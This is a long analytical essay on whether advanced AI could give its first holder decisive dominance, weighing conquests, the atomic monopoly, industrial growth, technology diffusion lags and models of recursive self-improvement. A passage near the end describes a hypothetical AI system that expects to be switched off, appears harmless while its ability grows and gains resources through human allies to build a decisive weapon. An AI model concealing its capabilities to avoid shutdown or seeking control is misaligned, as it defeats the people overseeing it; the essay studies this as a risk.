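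### Grading the two cases

| | Suddenness | Dominance | Attribution | Exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategic bombing, 1939–1945** | Fails | Fails against Britain, partly passes against Germany and Japan | Partly passes, alongside armies and navies | Fails |
| **Atomic bomb against Japan, 1945** | Passes on explosive power by weight | Passes | Disputed | Passes |
| **Atomic monopoly over the Soviet Union, 1945–1949** | Passes on explosive power by weight | Fails | Does not apply | Fails, since the Soviet Union built a bomb before the United States could exploit its lead |

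Japan's surrender is the closest match to the claim that one technology can make its holder suddenly dominant. Within days of first using the atomic bomb, the United States dictated terms to an enemy that could not counter it. But American submarines and mines had already cut off most of Japan's imports, and bombers had burned its cities. The Soviet Union also declared war on Japan between the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and historians still disagree about whether the bombs or the Soviet attack did more to cause the surrender. Japan could no longer win the war by then, so the bomb affected when and how the war ended more than who won it.

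The Soviet Union's low grade on exclusivity seems justified, even though 49 months is a long time in war. The United States had not won by then, and Harmon's committee did not think even a flawless attack in 1949 would have forced the Soviet Union to surrender.

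## How growth and inventions spread: the evidence for levelling up

The Soviet Union made an exceptional effort to match the American atomic bomb. Most inventions have spread without such an effort, and economists have measured how long they took to reach other countries. These measurements are the best evidence for levelling up. But economists have also found that a country can adopt a technology and still make little use of it decades later.

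### Hanson's growth eras

Before he debated AI with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson tried to summarise economic history in a few steady growth rates. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits two models to 54 estimates of world output, the earliest for about two million BC. For most of that time people lived close to subsistence, so economists estimate output mainly from population.

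| Era | Doubling time, simple model | Doubling time, preferred model |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unexplained, 1730–1903 | 58 years | None needed |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The simple model adds up separate economies, each growing at its own rate. It fits only with an extra era that Hanson found hard to interpret. His preferred model combines the output of the old economy, *x*, with that of the new one, *y*, as

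(*xᵃ* + *yᵃ*)^(1/*a*)

If *a* is 1, this is an ordinary sum. If *a* is large, only the bigger economy counts and the switch from old to new is sharp. If *a* is close to zero, the two growth rates blend and the transition is very long. The best fit is 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson attributes this difference to the fact that farmers and foragers competed for the same land, whereas farms and factories helped each other, since better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied better tools.

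This difference affects who gets displaced. Farmers took about 2,500 years to spread from Greece to Britain, arriving around 4000 BC, yet their descendants replaced nearly all of Britain's hunter-gatherers, because farmers wanted the foragers' land more than anything the foragers could sell them.

In both models, the economy grows at least fifty times as fast in each of the three main eras as in the one before, and in the preferred model over a hundred times as fast. In *Reality and Fantasy in Economic Revolutions*, Hanson (2006) adds that each transition took less time than the economy had previously taken to double. By that measure, the transition to industry could have taken up to nine centuries. The new way of growing also starts small inside the old economy. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to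 double.

Hanson thinks that fast-growing parts of an economy almost always slow down, because the size of the whole economy limits them. A town that makes cloth ten times as fast as its neighbours soon needs more cotton and more customers than they can provide. In a 2024 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, he made the same point about small parts of the world, and said that they do best by trading with everyone else so that all of them grow, and that the spread of innovations usually matters more than their invention. Yudkowsky agrees about the past. He says the country with the most knowledge does not pull further and further ahead because knowledge leaks across borders.

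### How much anyone knows about growth before 1800

The early figures are very weak. In a well-known 1993 paper, the economist Michael Kremer argued that growth had sped up in proportion to population for most of history. As far as Ben Garfinkel could tell in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Hanson's series relies on the same estimates for those millennia.

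Population estimates are very uncertain even for the last two thousand years. Estimates of the world's population in AD 1 range from about 170 million to 300 million or more. If it reached 425 million by 1500, it was doubling about every 1,100 years starting from the lower figure, or every 3,000 starting from the higher one. These estimates are too imprecise to show whether growth was speeding up.

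Garfinkel concluded that growth certainly accelerated around the Industrial Revolution, but that almost nothing suggests this continued an older trend. A single change of pace fits the evidence at least as well. In a long reply, the economist David Roodman pointed out that Garfinkel had mainly tested one version of the idea. Roodman writes the growth rate as

*g* = *sYᴮ*

where *Y* is world output and *s* is a constant. Kremer's version sets *B* at 1, so doubling the economy doubles its growth rate. Roodman estimates *B* at about 0.55, so doubling the economy raises the growth rate by 46 per cent. Growth still accelerates without limit, only less steeply. But his own model, fitted to figures up to 1700, gave only about a one in ten chance of output as high as it was in 1820. He therefore accepts that growth may have come in bursts, and he considers the data very bad too.

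Only the last of Hanson's transitions is well documented, and his dates and doubling times for foraging and farming are best read as rough guesses. His preferred model has also done poorly since he published it. In that model, the industrial mode overtakes the older one in 2020, and the world economy eventually doubles every six years. World output now takes about 25 years to double.

### Britain's gradual revolution

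Economic historians no longer think that British growth took off suddenly in the late eighteenth century. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that income per head grew by 1.08 per cent a year between 1780 and 1801 and by 1.61 per cent between 1801 and 1831. In 1985 Nicholas Crafts reduced these rates to 0.35 and 0.52 per cent. Cotton and iron had grown very fast, but they were a smaller part of the economy than earlier researchers had assumed. Crafts's rates imply that the average Briton's income rose by about a quarter between 1780 and 1831, rather than doubling as the older estimates implied.

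Stephen Broadberry and colleagues later reconstructed British output back to 1270. They found that income per head grew by 0.20 per cent a year until 1700 and by 0.48 per cent from 1700 to 1870, which shortened the doubling time from about 350 years to 145. Total output grew faster, by nearly 2 per cent a year in the early nineteenth century, mostly because the population was growing quickly.

Spinning came closest to a jump. A hand spinner in India needed about 50,000 hours to spin a hundred pounds of cotton. With Samuel Crompton's spinning mule, a British worker in 1780 needed about 2,000, and by 1795 a worker with a powered mule needed 300. But Crompton's machine combined features of two others, James Hargreaves's jenny of about 1764 and Richard Arkwright's water frame of 1769. Weaving remained mostly handwork for decades afterwards.

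Steam power improved more slowly. Thomas Newcomen built his first engine in 1712, and engines of his type burned about 45 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour. John Smeaton cut this to about 18 pounds in the 1770s and James Watt to about 9, and by the mid-1800s the best engines needed about 2. Crafts calculated in 2004 that steam added no more than 0.02 percentage points to annual productivity growth before 1830. Its contribution peaked at about 0.4 points between 1850 and 1870, more than eighty years after Watt patented his main improvement.

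Historians still disagree about how many improvements made up the Industrial Revolution. Crafts and Knick Harley credit most of the productivity growth to a few industries. Peter Temin objected in 1997 that if only those industries had improved, Britain should have been importing other manufactured goods. Instead it exported hardware, clothing, weapons and many other products, so a wide range of trades had probably become more efficient. Patents are some evidence for his view. Inventors took out about 200 in England in the 1760s and more than 900 in the first decade of the nineteenth century, for everything from pumps to buttons. On either view, no single invention accounts for the change in Britain's income.

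### Followers and stragglers

Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill at Cromford, in Derbyshire, in 1771. By 1784 a German merchant was running a copy near Düsseldorf, at a site he also named Cromford. Samuel Slater, who had been an apprentice in an English mill, memorised the design of the machinery and had a copy working in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. Britain forbade skilled workers to emigrate until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843, but these laws only slowed the copying.

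Paul Bairoch's estimates of shares in world manufacturing give an idea of how far Britain pulled ahead in the meantime. They are rough, especially for the early years.

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1830 | 1860 | 1880 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.9% | 4.3% | 9.5% | 19.9% | 22.9% | 13.6% |
| United States | 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 7.2% | 14.7% | 32.0% |
| Germany | 2.9% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 14.8% |
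| China | 32.8% | 33.3% | 29.8% | 19.7% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| India | 24.5% | 19.7% | 17.6% | 8.6% | 2.8% | 1.4% |

At its peak, Britain had about 2 per cent of the world's people and made more than a fifth of the world's manufactured goods. The United States had overtaken it by 1900, and Germany had done so by 1913. Countries that industrialised later grew even faster. In 1991 the World Bank calculated that Britain took 58 years from 1780 to double its income per head, the United States 47 years from 1839, Japan 34 years from 1885 and South Korea 11 years from 1966. Britain took even longer by Crafts's estimates.

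The Industrial Revolution therefore did not make Britain suddenly dominant. Britain shared its lead with other countries in western Europe and North America, but its lead over India and China lasted more than a century. That was long enough for Britain to use its factory-made ships and rifles against people who had none.

### Measured adoption lags

Diego Comin and several colleagues measured the spread of technology much more broadly. They plot how much of a technology each country uses over time, such as the number of telephones relative to the size of its economy. The curves have similar shapes but differ in when they start, which reflects the adoption lag (the years between an invention and its arrival in a country), and in how high they are, which reflects the intensity of use.

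*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found an average lag of 45 years between invention and adoption. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) found an average of 42 years for 25 technologies. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo), which has the most recent and widest set of estimates, found an average of 41 years for 31 technologies. The lag has been much shorter for newer technologies than for older ones.

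| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning spindles | 1779 | 117 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The lag between an invention and its adoption has shrunk most in poor countries. Using fitted trends, Fink and colleagues estimate that developing countries adopted an invention from 1820 after about 94 years and advanced economies after 39. For an invention from 1950, the estimated lags are 19 and 16 years.

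Some of this decline comes from the method. Researchers with data up to 2023 can't observe a forty-year lag for a network invented in 2009, and countries that haven't adopted it yet aren't included in the average. Only 57 per cent of the estimates passed the team's quality tests. A lag also includes any years when the technology was too expensive for almost everybody. Solar cells, invented in 1954, have an average lag of 56 years, mostly because they cost so much for so long.

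Countries also catch up in how much they use each technology. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that differences between countries in their use of a typical technology shrink by about 4 per cent a year, halving in about 17 years. The differences have shrunk three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. But the same countries tend to lead in one technology after another. If each great invention had brought a new group to the top, as in Patel's cycles, the rankings should have changed more often.

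These lags are much shorter than Hanson's eras, but still long compared with a war. Cortés took two years to conquer Tenochtitlan, so a weapon that takes forty years to spread can decide many conflicts before rivals acquire it.

### Inventors who arrived together

Leads are short partly because rivals copy, and partly because they often reach the same invention independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made separately, including calculus, the telegraph and natural selection. Within hours of each other on 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice that Gray was working on one.

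The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012) that several people independently come up with almost every important invention at about the same time, because they build on the same earlier work, respond to the same demand and can buy the same new materials. He thinks the rare exceptions were often accidents. John Howells and Ron Katznelson replied that Lemley had misread several of his cases, and that people he counted as simultaneous inventors had often worked on different devices or failed to make theirs work.

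We also can't work out from a list of simultaneous inventions how common they are, because nobody has a complete list of the inventions that only one person made. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price used apple picking to illustrate what chance alone would produce. If 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random, about 368 apples are left untouched, 368 are touched by one person and 264 by more than one. So about 42 per cent of the apples that anyone touches (264 of 632) are touched by more than one person. Simultaneous invention can therefore be common even when many possible inventions are missed.

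When more people search, fewer apples are missed. With 3,000 pickers, only about 50 apples remain, and 84 per cent of the apples found have more than one picker. This is close to Christiano's argument that valuable inventions attract many competitors, and it implies that leads should be shortest where the most people are competing.

Bell and Gray, however, read about the same experiments and used the same kinds of components. Societies that had no contact took much longer to match each other's inventions. People in the Near East, China and the Americas began farming independently, in some cases thousands of years apart. The people of the Americas had invented farming, cities and, in some places, writing long before 1492, but they faced the Spaniards without steel or horses.

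### Invention and wide use

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that using a technology widely matters more than being first. He emphasises general-purpose technologies, which keep improving and are useful in many industries. In his account, a country benefits from these over decades, as ordinary firms learn to use them, and it needs large numbers of competent engineers more than a few brilliant scientists. He rejects the common theory that a country rises by dominating a new industry, such as cotton or cars, and collecting the profits while its lead lasts.

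Ding's best example is the period from 1870 to 1914. Germany dominated chemicals, the most advanced new industry, and made most of the world's synthetic dyes, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits American machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread from gun-making to sewing machines, bicycles and cars. He also credits the colleges that trained mechanical engineers to use them. He makes a similar argument about the 1980s, when Japanese companies led the world in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected Japan's economy to overtake theirs. But American firms used computers in more industries, and Japan fell behind again.

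Electric power illustrates why this takes so long. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power in American factories. Their share passed half around 1920. Factory owners first replaced a steam engine with one large motor, and gained much more when they later rebuilt their factories with a small motor for each machine.

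Ding has only three main cases, and country size is a serious rival explanation for the most important one. By 1913 the United States had about twice as many people as Britain and enormous supplies of land, coal and oil. He is also explaining economic leadership, which is much less than conquest. His argument still weakens the case for a decisive first invention, because Germany and Japan led in the most admired industries of their time without overtaking the United States. Leads can still last, because foreigners who can buy a machine in a year may need a generation to train the engineers.

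### How long it takes to outgrow the world

A country could in principle become dominant without fighting anyone, simply by growing until it produced most of the world's output. Suppose that it starts with a share *s* of that output and grows at a rate *g* each year, while the rest of the world grows at *w*. After *t* years its output is *s*(1 + *g*)ᵗ and everyone else's is (1 − *s*)(1 + *w*)ᵗ. It reaches half of the total when these are equal, which happens after

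*t* = ln((1 − *s*)/*s*) / ln((1 + *g*)/(1 + *w*))

Early in its Industrial Revolution, Britain had roughly 3 per cent of world output and was growing at about 1.9 per cent a year, while the rest of the world grew at about 0.5 per cent. At those rates, a country would need about 251 years to match the output of the rest of the world combined. The calculation is ln(0.97/0.03) / ln(1.019/1.005) = 3.476 / 0.01383 ≈ 251.

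The wait depends far more on the difference in growth rates than on the starting share. A country that started with half the share, 1.5 per cent, would need only about 50 more years. But if growth in the rest of the world rises to 1.5 per cent a year, the wait increases from 251 years to nearly 900, and if the rest of the world grows as fast as the leader, the leader's share never rises.

The economist Angus Maddison estimated that Britain's share of world output rose from 2.9 per cent in 1700 to 9.0 per cent in 1870. Over the next four decades Britain's economy grew at about 1.9 per cent a year, but the world economy grew at 2.1 per cent, so Britain's share began to fall. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) says Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. Maddison's figures show a rise that large only from 1500, when England was a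 minor economy. From 1700 the increase was about threefold.

China is a more recent test. It produced about 5 per cent of world output in 1978 and then grew by about 10 per cent a year, according to official figures, while the rest of the world grew by about 3 per cent. If those rates had continued, China would have produced half of world output by 2023. It actually produced less than a fifth. China grew quickly partly because it could adopt methods that other countries had already developed, and it slowed down as fewer of these remained. Forethought considers such copying the strongest objection to the idea that one country could outgrow everyone else.

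### Slow and unequal spread

Comin and Mestieri, the economists who measured the lags, also provide the strongest evidence against an optimistic view of levelling up. They report that average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. New technologies reached non-Western countries sooner and sooner, but on average those countries used them only 47 per cent as intensively as Western ones did, and the gap was wider for newer inventions than for those of two centuries ago. In their model, differences in lags and intensity together explain about three quarters of the growth in the income gap. Late arrival mattered mainly in the nineteenth century and low use in the twentieth.

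Fink and colleagues see signs that this is changing. Developing countries fell further behind in how intensively they used each newer technology invented before 1990, but they have been catching up on those invented since. They even appear to use 4G networks 35 per cent more intensively than advanced economies do. The evidence for catching up comes from only three technologies, all mobile networks. The researchers also measured use by how many people live within range of a signal, and some of those people may not own a phone or be able to afford data. Incomes provide stronger evidence of a change. Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You found in *Converging to Convergence* (2021) that poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones since about 2000, after decades in which they did not.

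Colonial rule was one reason a technology could arrive early and still do little for the people who received it. India's first passenger railway opened in 1853, only 28 years after the first public steam railway in England. But British companies built most of India's locomotives until independence, and British engineers held most of the senior posts. Japan, which stayed independent, opened its first railway 19 years after India, also with British engineers. It built its first locomotive in 1893, under a grandson of the steam pioneer Richard Trevithick, and within about twenty years it was making most of its locomotives.

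Britain also taxed imports of Indian cloth heavily while selling its own cloth in India with little or no duty. Economic historians disagree about how much of India's industrial decline this caused, since machine-made cloth would have been cheaper anyway. The United States used high tariffs to protect its weavers while they learned to use the machines, but India, as a colony, could not choose to do the same. Dominance that began with one technology could therefore delay the spread of later ones.

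### Who belongs to the world that grows together

In his reply to Hanson, Liron Shapira goes further and argues that only the human part of the world has been growing together. Apes have lost much of their habitat, and the last known Tasmanian tiger died in 1936. People grow richer together because most of them have something to offer each other and because they care, to some extent, about each other's welfare. Horses shared in economic growth for as long as people needed them for transport. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960.

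Shapira fears people could end up in the horses' position once machines do their work better. Hanson answered that people can watch for this, which other species could not do. He would track the share of jobs machines take over, and he expects any acceleration to be visible over about five years. Animals also had no institutions for noticing a threat and acting together against it. Shapira thinks the warning will come too late. Tigers had decades to respond to industrial growth, but evolution needs hundreds of thousands of years.

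Horses and tigers are an extreme case because they could not copy human technology, but Shapira's argument also applies to some people. In eastern North America, Native nations that supplied furs and military help could bargain with European governments for generations. They lost most of that power when settlers came who wanted their land. In Tasmania, where several thousand Aboriginal people lived, British colonists began to arrive in 1803 and soon wanted the grasslands for sheep. By 1835, the colonial government had removed about 200 people, most of the survivors of war and disease, to a smaller island. The British wool trade grew quickly during those years, but Aboriginal Tasmanians had no share in it.

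## What the record implies for advanced AI: two arguments examined

People who forecast the effects of advanced AI draw opposite lessons from the same history. Some think that whoever first builds a very capable system could overpower everyone else, as the Spaniards did the Aztecs. Others think AI will spread as electricity and computers did, and that nobody will stay far ahead for long.

The argument from past dominance has four premises.

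1. Groups with a capability that their rivals lacked have repeatedly dominated those rivals.
2. Advanced AI will be a capability of this kind, and a greater one than any before it.
3. Its first holder will keep it exclusive for long enough to use it.
4. The holder will be able and willing to turn this lead into control.

If all four are true, the first holder of advanced AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The holder could be a government, a company or an AI system that acts on its own.

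The argument from gradual progress also has four premises.

1. Technologies rarely jump far ahead of their past trends.
2. Leads have become shorter because new technologies spread faster than old ones did.
3. AI will resemble earlier technologies in both respects.
4. Without a jump or a long lead, nobody can dominate.

If these are true, the transition will be gradual, and many countries and companies will share in it.

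Four premises can each be plausible and still be unlikely to all be true. If they are independent and each has a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 24 per cent. Both arguments could fail together, for example if AI improves gradually and one country dominates anyway.

### Which cases to count

Cortés and Pizarro are famous because they won. Suppose a historian knows of ten small expeditions that each overthrew a large state. If there were twelve attempts in all, such expeditions usually succeeded, but if there were two hundred, only one in twenty did. The historian can't tell which is true from the victories alone. Nobody has a full count of the failures, so we know that small forces have sometimes dominated large societies, but not how often to expect it.

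The cases are also few, and they depend on one another. Pizarro copied Cortés's method of kidnapping a ruler, and both men benefited from the same ships and the same diseases. Statisticians allow for this by working out how many independent cases a group is worth. If *n* cases have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Ten conquests with a correlation of 0.5 provide only as much evidence as 10/5.5, or fewer than two, independent ones. A hundred would provide about as much as two. The figure of 0.5 is a guess, but any substantial correlation has a similar effect. Evidence for gradual progress has the same weakness, because most of the technologies in diffusion studies spread through the same growing world economy.

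A forecaster also has to choose a reference class, and the choice can largely determine the answer.

| Reference class | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies in general | Did it ever make a big jump? | 8 to 24% did |
| Technologies since 1750 | Will it make a big jump this year? | About a 1% chance |
| AI Impacts' ten largest jumps | Did it make its owner dominant? | At most one in ten |
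| Bostrom's six American and Soviet races | Did the leader dominate its rival? | None did |
| Population replacements in prehistory | Did one group displace another? | All did, by definition |

Yudkowsky prefers comparisons such as Bitcoin and AlphaGo, a program that suddenly played the board game Go much better than earlier ones. He points out that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had most of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Christiano prefers chess programs, computers and ships. In Astral Codex Ten's imagined end to the exchange, one side calls AI slow because its metal case makes it like a turtle, and the other calls it fast because it is dangerous, like a tiger.

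AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* starts from how often technologies in general make large jumps, a rate it calls "extremely low". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly whatever people can.) The group found no convincing reason to expect such jumps more often in AI. But it had then verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. Its later count found fifteen robust ones, so the starting rate should probably be higher.

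*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) recommended studying the causes of AI progress instead of collecting analogies. That seems right, though Yudkowsky has often used one analogy himself.

### People and other apes

Astral Codex Ten compares the history of AI with human evolution, though it calls the analogy very forced. People and chimpanzees have been evolving separately for about seven million years. If the 500 million years since the Cambrian period correspond to the history of AI since 1955, those seven million years correspond to about one year.

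Yudkowsky also argues that large gains in thinking ability did not become drastically harder to achieve as humans evolved. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". He adds that people never used the gains from farming or science to give themselves bigger or faster brains, whereas an AI system could use its gains to improve itself in this way.

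In their debate, Hanson replied that culture made the difference, because once people could learn from one another, useful discoveries accumulated in the group. AI Impacts also suggests that people may owe their success to innovations such as language, which improved group intelligence. Henrich's account of Tasmania gives this some support, because the islanders lost complex tools without any known change in their brains.

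If Hanson is right, a slightly better design for a single AI system would not repeat the step from ape to human. A large network of systems that kept and passed on their discoveries would come closer. This is only partly reassuring, because AI systems already learn from an enormous amount of human writing and so do not have to build a culture from nothing.

The analogy with humans and apes works poorly for competition between developers, because a rival company can read an engineer's notes or hire her, and a chimpanzee can't. The analogy works better if AI systems become dominant and people are in the apes' position. Even then, people would start out controlling the computers and power stations, an advantage apes never had over us.

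### Can AI speed up its own progress?

Earlier machines helped people invent things but did not come up with the ideas. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

Whether that happens depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next, and how quickly. In the first nuclear reactor, which Yudkowsky uses as an illustration, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and output doubled every two minutes. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons appeared late, and the reaction would have died out without them. If the other neutrons had multiplied at the same rate on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI system that has to wait for new chip factories will improve itself much more slowly than one that only has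 to rewrite its software.

The feedback could also be too weak to matter. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, improvement grows only with the logarithm of the work invested. An AI system that invests 100 units of work gains 4.61 units of ability, and reinvesting that gain raises the total only to 4.65.

AI Impacts was sceptical of an explosion because positive feedback is common and rarely comes to dominate everything else. It said a quantitative model that predicted very fast growth could make the argument strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, have since worked out when AI could keep accelerating its own progress, even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. A version of their condition is

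*r* × *p* × *c* > 1

Here *r* is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1 per cent more research effort. Efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to train an equally capable model. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into its Capabilities Index, and *c* is the number of points a model gains on that index when efficiency rises about 2.7-fold. *p* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index.

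Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at 1 because they estimate that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. They set *c* at 6.5, so *p* has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point must make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points. At that rate, seven points would nearly triple research effort, which would be enough to triple efficiency again.

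Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 per cent. Engineers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since February 2025, when its benefit to engineers was unclear, and a 9 per cent gain per point, compounded over 16 points, multiplies productivity by about four. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to reach the threshold.

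At this estimate, *p* × *c* is about 0.56, so each gain leads to another a little over half as large. If that ratio stayed constant, the total would level off at about 2.3 times the original gain. Feedback this strong would speed up progress noticeably but would not sustain itself.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. Another survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2 to 4 per cent a point. But the benefit of each point has probably been rising. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Two of the economists, writing for the testing organisation METR (2026), conclude that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

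Acceleration could also begin and soon stop. Suppose that training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls only by about half, and it can't fall much further until somebody improves the other process. Experiments are another limit, and took about 90 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. Political opposition may also slow the supply of computers. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local protests.

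*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot may quickly clear the low branches but be unable to reach the high ones. A contest to train a small language model faster gives some evidence for this. It had produced 82 improvements, which together made training 33 times as fast. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 on improving a version that people had already optimised heavily, but the models made only small contributions. Newer models may do better.

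Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be limited to some skills. AI might improve rapidly at programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, but more slowly at running a factory or a government. AI Impacts describes how uneven progress could still produce a jump. A self-driving car has to be safe in every common situation before it can replace a driver, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. The objection is that people usually adopt such abilities separately, for example as a warning system in an ordinary car.

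Watching the rate of progress will not settle whether it is self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper that models the same feedback, finds that self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be fast without it.

### Perfect copies

Skills also pass more easily between AI systems than between people. In Henrich's model, small groups lose difficult skills because most learners end up worse than the expert they copy. A developer can copy a trained AI system exactly, and can use what some copies have learned to train the next version of them all. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI research might produce systems that learn efficiently during use, which could quickly turn narrow progress into broader progress.

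AI Impacts replies that all software is easy to copy, and that this rarely causes a jump because a new program usually replaces a slightly worse one on the same computers. That seems right about suddenness, but copying also affects exclusivity, and it may help rivals as much as the leader. Soviet spies obtained plans for the atomic bomb, but Soviet engineers still needed uranium and reactors, whereas someone who stole a trained AI model would need only enough computers to run it.

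Rivals can also learn a great deal without stealing. If a company sells access to its model, others can train their own models on that model's answers. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks that OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 made it much easier for others to build similar systems, even though the company published few details. But a developer that relied on AI for its research would have fewer employees who could leak its secrets.

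### Outgrowing everyone else

A lead in AI might let a country outgrow the rest of the world far sooner than Britain could have done. Suppose that the leader starts with 20 per cent of world output and grows by 30 per cent a year, while everyone else grows by 3 per cent. By the same formula that gave about 251 years for a country growing at Britain's early industrial rates, it produces half of world output after

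ln(0.8/0.2) / ln(1.30/1.03) = 1.386 / 0.2328 ≈ 6 years

The leader would have to keep its higher growth rate to itself for all six years. If the others matched its 30 per cent growth after seven months and then kept pace, the leader's share would rise only from 20 to 22 per cent. If they took two years to match it, the leader's share would rise to 28 per cent.

Davidson's 2025 article on this possibility starts from a different assumption, that larger economies might grow faster. AI systems and robots would be workers that an economy could manufacture, so more output would pay for more workers, who would produce still more output. He illustrates this with

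*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting output and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output. Suppose that the leader starts with an output of 1 and its rival with 0.8, and that *k* is 0.03 a year. The leader then begins by growing at 3 per cent. After 30 years its output is 10 and the rival's is 2.9, so the leader has gone from 1.25 times the rival's output to 3.5 times. The formula gives infinite output a few years later, so it can describe only part of the process.

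Countries that trade with each other tend to grow together, more like a single economy, so Davidson thinks a leader would first need more than half of world output. He considers this plausible for the United States, which has about a quarter. He estimates that a rise like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would take the American share to about 70 per cent, but that estimate uses his figure of an eightfold rise. Maddison found a smaller rise, which took Britain 170 years, from 1700 to 1870. A rise of that size would take the United States from 25 to only 52 per cent, barely more than half.

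Cutting off trade would also reduce output, because no country makes everything it needs. In Davidson's example, output everywhere falls to a third of its former level. He thinks a leader might accept that loss if its economy could recover within months, or might avoid most of it by separating gradually.

Davidson finds it harder to see how the leader would stop others from copying its technology. American AI systems would be most useful if they could direct workers and machines around the world. If they taught a German factory to build robots, those robots would build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid its companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest only with a large, coordinated effort to block copying. That effort might come from an alliance that extends its controls on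 chip exports, or from a small group that seizes power in the leading country.

A temporary lead could become permanent if its holder claimed most of the solar system's energy. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy output.

Davidson thinks a single company is less likely to succeed. Suppose it owns $1 trillion of machines and buildings, the rest of the world owns $400 trillion, and rivals will match its AI in nine months. It can overtake the rest of the world in that time only if its capital doubles about every month, since nine doublings would multiply it by 512. Davidson originally expected capital to double about once a year soon after AGI arrived, so overtaking would take almost nine years. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because the AI systems directing the work could by then be well beyond human level.

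An AI system acting for itself would need machines and energy too, but it might gain them through human allies, as Kokotajlo says the conquistadors did. It might also hide its progress. Astral Codex Ten describes a system whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and which needs an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon. If it expects people to switch it off, its best plan is to appear harmless for a year. Observers would then see a sudden jump even though its ability had grown smoothly. The American atomic monopoly shows that a holder may also decline to use its advantage, but the reasons for American restraint might not apply to an AI system.

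### How long leads last now

*GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (The Decoder) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Capabilities Index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead has changed hands 17 times since then, and the median model has held it for about seven weeks.

These figures count models rather than companies, so a model's lead can end while its company stays ahead with a newer one. According to ProPakistani, Anthropic had gone more than a year without the lead when its Claude Fable 5 overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in 2026. The score was 161 to 160, a difference that may mean nothing, since an earlier edition of the index put GPT-5.5 Pro at 159 with an uncertainty range of 156 to 167.

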